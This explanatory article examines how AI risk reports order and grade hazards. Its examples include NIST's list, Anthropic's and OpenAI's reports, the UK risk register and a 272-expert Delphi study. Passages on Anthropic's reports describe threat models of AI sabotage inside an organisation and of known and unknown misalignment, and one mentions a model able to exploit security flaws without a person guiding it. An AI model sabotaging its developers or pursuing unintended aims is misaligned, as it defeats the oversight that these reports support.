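# How the Ranking and Presentation of AI Risks Affects Readers

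## Severity, likelihood and priority: the basic terms

An AI risk report describes how an AI system could cause harm. Developers publish such reports with their models, and governments and standards bodies publish more general ones as guidance. The shortest common form is the model card, a public document describing an AI model, its intended uses and its limitations. A system card is a developer's longer report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a system it has released. Because a full report covers many possible harms, its writers must decide which to put first, which to mark as serious and which to leave out. These choices may affect what readers remember, how worried they become and whether they use the system. Few researchers have tested this on AI reports, so much of the evidence comes from work on medicines, industrial risk and the wording of probabilities.

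The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names twelve risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) in a volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons comes first, confabulation (confident but false output) second, and data privacy fourth. The list is alphabetical, and NIST does not grade the risks. A hospital manager might use this list to decide whether doctors may use an AI system that summarises patient records. Confabulation is probably the most pressing risk in that case, because a false summary could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, a danger NIST mentions. Weapons information matters much less there, but the manager could not learn that from the order of the list.

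### Hazard, severity and likelihood

Risk analysts usually split the question "What is the risk?" into three questions. The textbook chapter *The Words of Risk Analysis* lists them as what can go wrong, how likely that is and what the consequences would be. The terms hazard, likelihood and severity correspond to these questions.

A hazard is a specific way an AI system could lead to harm, listed as one entry in a report. For example, the hospital's system might leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) uses the word more broadly, for any source of risk whose potential consequences relate to harm. How finely an author divides hazards can affect their ranking. NIST's data privacy entry covers leaks, unauthorised use and the re-identification of people in anonymous data. If an author split it into three hazards,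 none would be more likely than the original, and all three might rank lower by likelihood.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. A missed allergy could kill a patient, while a clumsy sentence in a summary slows a doctor down by a few seconds. Some sources call this "impact" or "magnitude". One common way to rate the severity of an injury is by whether the victim can recover. OPSS, the UK's product-safety regulator, describes European guidelines with four severity categories based on factors such as how reversible an injury is. Reversibility can also help rate some AI harms. A hospital can correct a wrong summary before anyone acts on it, but it cannot call back leaked records. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes, however, that discrimination and violations of human rights are hard to capture even in rough qualitative grades.

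Likelihood is the probability of a harm over a stated period and under stated conditions. For example, a given patient might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmed by a missed allergy during a year in which a doctor checks every summary. The chance would be different without the checks. The likelihood of an error also differs from the likelihood of the harm it can cause. If a system omits an allergy from 1 summary in 1,000, and 2% of those omissions end with a patient taking the wrong drug, the error is fifty times as likely as the harm. Ranking some risks by the likelihood of the error and others by the likelihood of the harm would produce a meaningless order.

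Aven and colleagues treat "likelihood" and "probability" as synonyms, but they distinguish probabilities that describe frequency in repeated trials from those that express a person's degree of belief. Many AI hazards have little history from which to calculate a frequency. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harms remain limited for the vast majority of risks, as Computer Weekly reported. Authors may have to ask experts for estimates of rare and very severe hazards, and Ziosi and colleagues say the limits of this method for advanced AI are still poorly explored. A likelihood in an AI report may therefore be a summary of opinion, even if it looks precise.

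### Expected harm and the ranking criterion

Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, when both are in real quantities such as probabilities and deaths, or probabilities and euros. Aven and colleagues give a version with an extra step, which suits AI systems well because people often stand between an error and its consequences:

Expected harm = P(hazard occurs) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × average damage, given both

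With the figures above and an invented average cost of €50,000 per injured patient, the hospital's expected harm from missed allergies is 0.001 × 0.02 × €50,000, or €1 per summary, which comes to €200,000 a year for 200,000 summaries. Grades do not allow this calculation. If an author gives a hazard 4 out of 5 for severity and 2 out of 5 for likelihood, the product of 8 does not measure expected harm, because a severity of 4 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 2.

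Expected harm is of limited use even when it is calculated from real quantities. Aven and colleagues write that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise". The hospital's €200,000 is an average over many summaries, so the actual bill may come fairly close to it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths has an expected value of 100 deaths, but no one should plan for that outcome, because the event either kills about a million people or does not occur. For such cases, the same glossary includes descriptions of risk that state each scenario, its probability and its consequence separately.

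The ranking criterion is the quantity an author uses to order hazards. A hospital that ranked by severity might put the missed allergy first, while one that ranked by likelihood might start with clumsy sentences. Ranking by expected harm can produce a different order again, and authors can also use other criteria. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built software that drafts risk reports for AI models and ranks hazards by how many example uses they affect, with extra priority for those that have already caused harm in recorded incidents. They present this as a simple first method because there is no settled way to quantify priority. NIST suggests that organisations may wish to allocate resources according to severity and likelihood, but leaves them to work out both.

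A ranking compares hazards only with one another, so some hazard comes first even on a list of trivial ones. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a manager also needs a standard from outside the ranking. Ziosi and colleagues describe a process in which an organisation sets its criteria beforehand, compares the results of its risk analysis with them, and then either accepts the risk or reduces it and assesses it again. They find it unclear how to combine judgements about single hazards, and in particular whether one unacceptable hazard should make the whole system unacceptable.

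### Four choices in presentation

A prioritised presentation is any format that shows readers which hazards matter most. Authors can create one by choosing which hazards to include, what order to put them in, what grade or score to give each one, and which to emphasise visually.

The choice of which risks to include comes before any ranking, and readers can easily miss it. NIST listed only risks with some existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The rule is defensible, but a reader who took the twelve entries for a complete list would not learn about the hazards that some researchers consider the most severe.

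A list of risks can be reordered without changing the wording of its entries. In a footnote, NIST suggests another order for its risks, starting with technical failures of the model, followed by misuse by people and then effects on society. Confabulation would then come first, and weapons information would drop to sixth.

Some forms of risk grade carry more information than others. According to Ziosi and colleagues' summary, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a likelihood and severity pair such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Authors often place such pairs in a risk matrix, a grid that assigns each hazard to a cell, with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. A single word is quick to read but doesn't show whether a hazard is rare and terrible or common and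 mild. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to make estimates usable for readers without concealing the uncertainty or the several ways harm could arise.

Emphasis covers colour, bold type, size, icons and boxes. It usually follows the grade, as when a designer prints "critical" in red, but an author can also put an entry in a box without moving or regrading it. Most redesigned reports change several of these things at once. If readers then respond differently, the designers know that the redesign had an effect but not which change caused it.

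### Five outcomes in the reader

Risk communication researchers measure quite different things when they test whether a format "works". Five of these measures matter for AI reports.

| Outcome | Meaning | A test for the hospital manager |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What the reader remembers afterwards | Name as many of the twelve hazards as possible without the report |
| Understanding | Whether the reader has correctly grasped the content | Say which of two hazards is more likely |
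| Perceived severity | How bad the reader thinks a harm would be | Rate a missed allergy from 0 to 10 |
| Decision confidence | How sure a person says they are of a choice they have made | Rate certainty about the decision just taken |
| Deployment judgement | A decision or stated opinion on whether, where or with what safeguards to use the system | Approve it, refuse it, or allow it only on certain wards |

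Medical researchers make similar distinctions. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, van der Mee, Schaper and colleagues (2024) separated the outcomes measured in 18 studies into feelings, perceived size of risk, understanding, liking for a format, intention, action and memory. All 18 measured some kind of perception, but only three measured memory and one measured action, presumably because asking people what they think of a chart is far easier than following what they do next.

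The five outcomes do not necessarily follow from one another, so a reader who remembers more may not understand more, worry about the right things or decide better. In *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information* (2017), eye-tracking and recall data indicated that participants looked at the numbers and remembered them to some extent, yet many judged the risk to be less severe than medical experts did. Similarly, a manager could remember an AI system's error rate and still have little sense of whether it is high.

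A format that has more influence on people's intentions can be harder to understand. In *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) compare two ways of describing a change in risk: the relative difference ("half the risk") and the absolute probabilities ("from 2% to 1%"). The relative difference has more influence on what people intend to do, but people calculate more accurately with the absolute probabilities. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for every outcome and that communicators have to start from their goal.

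Decisions also depend on things outside the report. The experiment *Assessing the Effect of Nonvisual Information Factors in Pandemic-Related Video Communication* (2023) relies on the theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions depend on their attitudes, what they believe others expect of them and how much control they think they have. The manager may fully understand the allergy hazard and still approve the system because every neighbouring hospital uses it. Or the manager may come to see the hazard as more severe but still put the system into use, with a second check on each summary.

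Decision confidence is the hardest of the five to interpret. It could drop because a report confused its readers, or because they now recognize that the choice is difficult. So it helps when researchers measure the quality of people's reasoning separately, as Rao and colleagues did by having three evaluators score participants' written explanations.

### Who reads the reports, and for what

Developers compare models' risks when choosing one for a product, so two reports that rank risks by different criteria serve them badly, even if each report is sound. Executives decide whether their organisation releases or adopts a system, and on what terms. Ziosi and colleagues mention gradual release, restricted access and access through the developer's own servers as possible terms. Companies also use systems internally before any release, and much less is known about those decisions.

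Regulators have to decide which rules apply to a system and whether a company's reasons for going ahead are good enough. According to *Risk levels*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the EU's AI Act sets requirements for an AI system based on its level of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm. A grade can therefore have legal as well as psychological consequences. Members of the public mostly decide whether to use a product and how far to rely on it, and they can seldom add safeguards beyond checking the output.

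No single order suits all these readers. Weapons information may belong at the top for a national regulator and near the bottom for the hospital. Results from one audience also may not hold for another, so Rao and colleagues tested their reports on designers and media professionals as well as developers.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can analyse published documents to learn how authors order and grade hazards, but not how readers respond. They can use theory to prove that a ranking method must put some hazards in the wrong order, whether or not readers notice. Expert surveys collect judgements of severity and likelihood, and show how much specialists disagree. To find out whether a format affects readers, researchers need a randomised experiment, which assigns readers to formats at random. Researchers can also observe real decisions, where something is at stake, but organisations rarely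 change their reports without changing other things too, so it is hard to isolate what caused a decision.

Experiments come in two main designs. In a between-group experiment, each participant sees one version and the researchers compare the groups. One experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) randomly assigned each person to one of five formats at one of four levels of risk, and measured risk perception and worry separately. In a within-subject experiment, every participant sees every version. Rao and colleagues had each person work with both an ordinary model card and a report from their software, each for a different AI model, in random order.

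In a within-subject design, each person reads both versions, so differences in expertise or temperament matter less and the study needs fewer participants. However, reading one version can affect how people respond to the other. Someone who has just read a report with hazards graded in red and amber may judge the plain version worse because it lacks grades, or may guess what the researchers hope to see. Randomising the order spreads these effects across both versions but doesn't remove them. A between-group experiment avoids the problem but needs more participants. It also better matches the situation of the hospital manager, who has only one version of the report to read.

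## How published AI risk reports order and grade hazards

Few published AI documents rank their hazards against one another. Most model cards omit hazards. Large developers usually assess separately for each hazard whether the model has reached a fixed level of danger, so the order on the page often reflects company policy more than priority. Government documents vary, and the main rules on AI reporting call for likelihood and severity but don't specify which hazard to list first.

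### Model cards

In July 2024, Rao and colleagues collected the records of 765,973 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Of these, 461,181 had a model card. The researchers searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, or responsibility and safety, and 64,116 cards, or 14%, had at least one. The risk text in 96% of those cards exactly duplicated another card's, and removing the copies left 2,672 different texts.

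Copied text can be accurate, since many models on the site are adapted versions of others and probably share some of their weaknesses. But adaptation can add new hazards that a section copied from the original card would not cover. For example, a general language model might invent facts, while a version adapted to summarise medical records might also leave out a patient's allergies.

The 14% is a share of all cards, including many that hardly anyone reads. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 32,000 cards, in which 17% had sections on risks and limitations, compared with 39% of the 100 most downloaded. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 popular cards from February 2026 and found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Eighteen cards are too few to show that reporting has improved. Even if they were a random sample,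 the true share among popular models could be anywhere from about 41% to 87%. The sampled cards were also more than twice as long as typical popular ones, and a card with a section on intended use counted even if it described no hazards.

Cards that do discuss hazards may group them under headings without ranking them. Wu and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator whose card has sections on misuse, out-of-scope use, limitations and bias. Readers can quickly find a particular kind of hazard, but they can't tell whether bias matters more than misuse. When Rao and colleagues interviewed 16 developers about what a risk report should contain, one asked for a visual cue to show, for example, that three out of six risks were the major ones.

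### Anthropic's risk reports

The large AI companies publish much longer documents, but their formats differ. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards for new models, Microsoft issues "transparency notes", and Google relies mainly on model cards and developer guides. Meta had written 22 system cards, many of them about how Facebook and Instagram rank content. There is no standard structure, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect this to confuse organisations trying to compare products.

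Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes risk reports that cover all its models together, including those it uses only internally. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with four "threat models", or routes by which AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Its summary grades them in this order:

| Threat | Overall risk, in Anthropic's words |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside an organisation | "Very low but not negligible" |
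| Automated research and development | "Very low" |
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

The report discusses the threat with the highest grade last. Its introduction lists the four threats in a different order, with weapons first, so neither order seems meant to show priority. A reader of only the first chapter would learn a lot about sabotage and nothing about the hazard Anthropic considered the larger risk.

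Anthropic prioritised threats mainly when choosing which ones to include. It looked for a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood. It also considered whether AI had a clear role, whether past events made the scenario believable, and whether there would be much early warning. According to a footnote, the company sometimes roughly estimates expected damages (that is, expected harm) and at other times reasons informally about which threats would score highly.

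Another footnote gives an example of this reasoning. Sabotage by an AI might not be catastrophic in itself, but it could make a later catastrophe more likely. If it raised the likelihood by half, Anthropic reasons, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe. To use invented numbers, if sabotage raised the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 3%, the added percentage point would be half the original risk, with the same severity. The summary gives readers only the grades, without figures like these.

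Anthropic also assesses each risk in two ways. The "marginal" risk is what its own models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the "absolute" risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten companies sell equally capable models, each may add little to the danger even when the total is large, so a regulator would probably want to see the absolute risk before ranking the risks.

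The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) puts misalignment first (roughly, an AI acting on aims its developers did not intend), followed by automated research and weapons. Much of the misalignment chapter consists of numbered claims that rely on likelihood words. For instance, Anthropic considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Readers may take these words to mean quite different probabilities.

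A blog post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains how the claims fit together. Anthropic divides the main misalignment risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It then breaks each part down in the same way:

Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

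This resembles the expected-harm formula, with an extra term for safeguards, but most of the inputs are words. According to the post's summary, known misalignment has a "high" probability, because Anthropic has already seen examples, while the other two terms are "low". For unknown pervasive misalignment, the probability is "very low", the unprevented share is "somewhat low", and Anthropic gives no grade for the harm. These words can't be meaningfully multiplied, and neither can grades out of 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that it helps much unless someone can measure its terms.

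The final grade for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the company's claims still pointed to a very low risk, but it chose the higher grade because it had become less certain. A reader could not tell from the word "low" alone whether Anthropic's estimate of the risk or its uncertainty had increased.

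A grade can also stay the same while the risk changes. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 very low but "not completely negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 made a similar comparison with earlier Sonnet models. A reader who noted only the grades would have seen no change until August, although Anthropic had reported an increase in April by comparing the risk with that of previous models.

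Outside reviewers have also questioned whether the evidence supports the ratings. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, examined the February chapter on automated research, with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support a rating of "very low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the later rating as "low" and notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests could no longer distinguish well between strong models.

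Anthropic's list of threat models does not include hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that hacking has no chapter, rating or threshold of its own, even though cyber incidents account for more of the changes in the August document than anything else. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves to include, but finds the omission odd. A hospital manager would also find little in such a report about false statements in patient summaries. These could kill individual patients, but Anthropic reserves the reports for harms on a far larger scale.

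Anthropic's system cards cover more topics. The section numbers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the November card first describes the model's training, then the tests that Anthropic's safety policy requires. Next comes a chapter on hacking, followed by general safeguards and the safety of AI agents. This order mostly follows the policy, so a hazard could become more urgent without appearing earlier in the card.

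### Capability thresholds

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI begins its account of GPT-6 Astra by ranking "the most important things to know" about the launch in a numbered list. The first item is that the model has reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a hazard that has no chapter in Anthropic's report. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI (2026) opens the full system card with the same overview, so readers see the list before the detailed results.

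A capability threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before its developer treats a hazard as serious. To set the thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first selected hazards that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and then described the capabilities that could lead to harm on that scale. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI tests each model against these descriptions.

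This procedure sets the severity class before anyone tests the model. The test measures what the model can do, but the likelihood of harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it, and how well the safeguards work. For example, a model available to 50 vetted testers and one available to 100 million people could both reach a Critical threshold, although the second is more likely to be misused. Developers mostly discuss these other factors in prose.

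Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four domains in which early research suggested that severe risk was most likely to arise: weapons information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It treats misalignment separately, with what it calls an exploratory approach. Likelihood and severity thus both helped determine which domains to cover, but the company assesses each domain against its own "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it addresses risks in proportion to their severity. This is a principle for choosing safeguards and need not affect the order of a report.

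Thresholds let a developer decide in advance what it will do when a model reaches one, but they are less useful for ranking. A model that has almost reached a threshold gets the same result as one that is nowhere near it, and two hazards below their thresholds look equally unimportant. Google DeepMind partly addressed this in April 2026 by adding "tracked capability levels", which, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, prompt an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a critical level. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes an Anthropic policy that puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

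Developers can also change a threshold between reports. Anthropic revised two in its August edition, one for automated AI research and one for novel weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the new weapons threshold is narrower, because it considers only whether a model could replace scarce human experts. A model that is below the threshold in both editions has passed two somewhat different tests, so the results may not show a trend.

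### The international report and the UK register

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 sorts risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. It does not rank them. Within malicious use, AI-generated content and crime come first, and biological and chemical weapons come last, although these weapons could kill far more people. The report mostly describes likelihood in prose. For instance, it says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models might help novices make such weapons. "Could not rule out" describes the evidence and is compatible with a very wide range of probabilities.

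The UK's 2025 *National Risk Register* compares risks directly, placing most of its acute risks, which include floods, terrorist attacks and industrial accidents, on a five-by-five matrix. Severity, which the register calls "impact", runs from "minor" to "catastrophic". The five likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. A pandemic, for example, is in the catastrophic row and the 5% to 25% band. But the detailed entries are grouped by theme, so a reader has to look at the matrix to see which risks are rated highest.

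Even the percentages are not fully comparable, because the government estimates the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but the likelihood of malicious attacks over two. An attack with a 4% chance over two years falls in the 1% to 5% band. If the danger stayed constant, its chance over five years would be nearly 10%, which would put it one band higher.

Each entry on the matrix represents a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. The likelihood applies to that scenario, not to every event of the same kind. Minor floods happen every year, for instance, but the register gives the likelihood of a very bad one. A hospital could rate the risks of its AI system the same way. It might estimate the likelihood and severity of a faulty update that removes allergies from thousands of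 summaries before anyone notices. This prevents an author from combining the likelihood of a small error with the severity of a disaster. But someone still has to decide what is reasonable, and a milder scenario would usually be more likely and less severe.

AI has no cell of its own on the matrix. The government classes it as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up over a long period, and discusses it in a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* published in July 2025. The register therefore does not show whether the government considers AI more dangerous than a pandemic. The distinction between acute and chronic risks also fits AI rather poorly, since AI could contribute both to sudden events such as cyberattacks and to slow changes in the labour market.

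### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act adds "systemic risk", which it defines by significant effects that can spread at scale, without mentioning probability. A company could therefore reasonably use severity to decide which systemic risks to examine, and consider probability later.

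Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then estimate the probability and severity of harm, decide whether the risk is acceptable and send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. The code lists what the report must contain but does not require companies to put the greatest risk first.

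In its main *AI Risk Management Framework*, from 2023, NIST defines risk in a similar way and advises organisations to prioritise the treatment of risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. Because this advice is about what to work on first, it could produce a poor order for a reader. An engineer might reasonably put a moderate hazard that is easy to fix at the top of the list, while a buyer choosing between systems would probably care more about a worse hazard that nobody yet knows how to fix.

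None of the three prescribes an order of presentation. A publisher could also offer different views of the same information. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built an online tool that displays AI models' test results in separate research and policy modes. Most of the documents described above use the same order for everyone, even when they have several kinds of reader.

| Document | Ranking criterion | Likelihood format | Severity format | Reader |
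|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face model cards | Usually none; hazards grouped by heading | Prose, if any | Prose, if any | Developers and other users |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | None among the three threats; damage and likelihood guide selection | Words such as "very unlikely" | Catastrophic harm only | Public and regulators |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overview | Importance to the safety of the launch | Prose about what the model can do | Capability threshold, such as "Critical" | Public |
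| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro report | None; separate test for each domain | Prose | Critical capability levels | Public |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | None; three categories | Mostly prose | Mostly prose | Policymakers |
| UK *National Risk Register*, 2025 | Position on a risk matrix | Five percentage bands | Five grades, "minor" to "catastrophic" | Resilience practitioners, including businesses |
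| Model reports under the EU code | None prescribed | Words or percentages | Words or amounts of damage | EU AI Office |
| NIST's list of generative AI risks, 2024 | None; alphabetical | No grade | No grade | Organisations that build or use AI |

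## Why ranking by severity and ranking by likelihood disagree

An author who follows NIST's framework or the EU's code of practice has to estimate both likelihood and severity, but must still choose which to rank by. This choice can reverse the order of the hazards, because companies tend to redesign or withdraw products that often cause very serious harm, and the hazards that remain are mostly either common and mild or rare and severe.

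### An invented example: four hazards of a hiring assistant

Suppose an employer uses an AI assistant to summarise job applications and suggest whom to interview. The employer's risk team estimates the probability that each of four hazards causes harm in a given year, and the size of the harm if it happens, in units such as thousands of euros. The figures are invented.

| Hazard | Probability in a year | Severity (harm units) | Expected harm |
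|---|---|---|---|
| A. Biased rejections of applicants | 0.9 | 200 | 180 |
| B. Leak of applicants' data | 0.04 | 6,250 | 250 |
| C. Invented details in summaries | 0.99 | 50 | 49.5 |
| D. Network shutdown by attackers who get in through the assistant | 0.0025 | 80,000 | 200 |

By likelihood, the order is C, A, B, D. By severity, it is the reverse, D, B, A, C. By expected harm, it is B, D, A, C. All three orders are correct. The employer will almost certainly find invented details in summaries this year (C), would suffer most from a network shutdown (D), and would lose most, on average, to data leaks over many years (B).

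The hazards differ much less in expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity, than in either factor alone. The most severe hazard is 1,600 times as bad as the mildest, and the most likely is about 400 times as likely as the rarest, but the largest expected harm is only five times the smallest. The two factors largely cancel out because the common hazards are mild and the rare ones are severe. The ranking by expected harm therefore depends on fairly small differences between estimates.

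If the probability of a network shutdown doubled to 0.5% a year, its expected harm would rise to 400 and it would rank first, but if the probability halved to 0.125%, its expected harm would fall to 100 and it would rank third, behind biased rejections. It ranks second only while its probability is between 0.225% and about 0.31%. No risk team could estimate the chance of such an attack that precisely, and converting the numbers to risk matrix scores would only hide this uncertainty. The rankings by likelihood and severity are more stable. Even if a shutdown were ten times more or less likely, it would still rank last by likelihood and first by severity.

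### A study of 272 experts

Estimates from real experts also produce different rankings for severity and likelihood. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets them learn from good arguments without feeling pressure to agree with the most senior person. The study ran in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

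For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The full scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy, democratic norms and the environment. These are its thresholds for physical and financial harm:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
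| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

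A risk counts as catastrophic in this study if it reaches that level in any one of the ten areas, so a 20% probability of catastrophe is not a 20% probability of a million deaths. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if the economy were otherwise flourishing. Another treated scams that cost $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because they would add up to $100 billion over five years.

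The financial scale also has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", and a loss of $50 billion would fall into it. Saeri and colleagues created the gap when they raised the top threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year.

### Three measures and three orders

The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were these:

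| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) | Experts naming it a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | Not in the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 23.5% |
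| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Not in the top five |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to build AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. "False information" covers only what AI systems spread unintentionally, and deliberate disinformation is a separate risk.

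The top three risks have the same mean severity to two decimal places. When risks are ranked by probability of catastrophe, competitive dynamics falls behind power centralisation, and false information drops to seventh at best, below misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%). When they are ranked by concern, weapons and cyberattacks come first, power centralisation second, and large-scale disinformation and influence third (22.1%), followed by dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality, tied at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI ranks 8th by concern but 20th by severity.

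What the study calls "severity" is also not severity in the usual sense of how bad a harm would be if it happened. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, explains the calculation with an example. If a risk has a 20% chance of being negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic, multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results gives the expected severity:

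0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55

The score therefore already includes likelihood, which makes it more like expected harm. But it uses grades in place of real quantities, and these grades give rare disasters very little weight. Suppose the hiring team graded invented details as "minor" (2), a network shutdown as "catastrophic" (5) and a year without either as "negligible" (1). Invented details would score 1.99 and the shutdown only 1.01, although the shutdown has about four times the expected harm. Ranking by probability of catastrophe avoids this problem, but it ignores all harm below the catastrophic level.

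The chart plots each risk by its expected severity and by the probability that the harm is at least substantial. Because both numbers come from the same answers, they tend to rise together. The chart has no separate measure of how bad each harm would be if it occurred, so a reader might mistake this pattern for evidence that the worst AI risks are also the most likely.

Assumptions about safeguards also change the ranking. With pragmatic mitigations, the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 17% to 7%. Environmental harm was then at 12%, the same as dangerous capabilities and as weapons and cyberattacks. The business-as-usual ranking may suit a government deciding where to act, while a buyer whose supplier already has safeguards may need the ranking that assumes mitigations.

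The order also varies between accounts of the study. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, lists competitive dynamics second among the most severe risks. The press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), lists it third. The paper's executive summary omits competitive dynamics from the highest-severity risks, even though it shares the top score. The chart on MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* web page sorts the risks by the catastrophic level by default. These differences are understandable when scores are this close, but someone who read only one version could give the order too much weight.

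Some headlines omit the ranking criterion. MIT Sloan's article on the study, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, ranks the risks by urgency, which depends on how much worse things get if people wait. The experts never rated that. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) says that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. In the study, 21.6% of the experts named dangerous capabilities as a top concern, and the average probability of a catastrophe from them was 21.5%. These figures are easy to confuse because they happen to be almost the same, but neither is the share of scientists who think AI could develop dangerous capabilities.

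### How firm the ranks are

The 95% intervals come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing answers and recalculating the average. They show roughly how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not the range in which the true probability of a catastrophe lies. If all the experts made the same mistake, the interval could be narrow and still miss the true probability.

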